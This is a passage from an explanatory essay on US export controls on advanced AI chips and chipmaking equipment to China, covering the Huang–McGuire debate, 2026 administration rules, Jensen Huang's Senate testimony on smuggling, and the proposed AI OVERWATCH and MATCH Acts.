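The ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, but the limits on machines and memory stop it from making enough chips to serve them. In testimony to a House committee in November, McGuire (2025) argued that restricting the key inputs to chipmaking is the best way to stop China from matching American and allied production. Someone could accept that and still agree with Huang about finished chips. The US would then sell Nvidia chips to China to take customers from Huawei, while still blocking the machines that Huawei's suppliers need. McGuire opposes this combination because the chips would strengthen Chinese AI, whoever made them.

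### What Washington decided in 2026

The Trump administration began the year with roughly that combination. In January it opened the way for H200 sales, as Huang wanted, and left the controls on machines and memory in place. It later moved towards McGuire's position on chips with the guidance on Chinese subsidiaries in May and the rule on rented computing in November.

Scandal may have shaped the November rule as much as evidence did. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which described the rule as a sign of how "the Jensen Huang saga" was influencing policy. The saga concerned Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under scrutiny over Chinese access to Nvidia chips. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged for the first time that Nvidia's advanced chips were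 being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls.

Congress is considering a partial ban on chip sales to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, agreed on the day of the hearing to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It would leave the H200, a generation older, under case-by-case licensing. The act would be a compromise between Huang's side, which could still sell an older chip, and McGuire's, which would keep the best ones out of China.

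Another bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines. It would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted restrictions on both sales and servicing comparable to American ones, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). If they hadn't, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their companies' equipment. This would address ITIF's complaint that foreign competitors pick up the sales Americans lose, but by forcing those competitors to comply. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", and his government is trying to get the measure removed from the defence bill.

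The MATCH Act would also increase both the harm and the benefit to China's chip industry that are at issue in Xu's claim. SMIC would find it harder to keep its imported DUV machines running, which would hurt production immediately. Chinese toolmakers would get more of the orders that foundries now place in the Netherlands and Japan, and would improve fastest in etching and cleaning, where they are already good.
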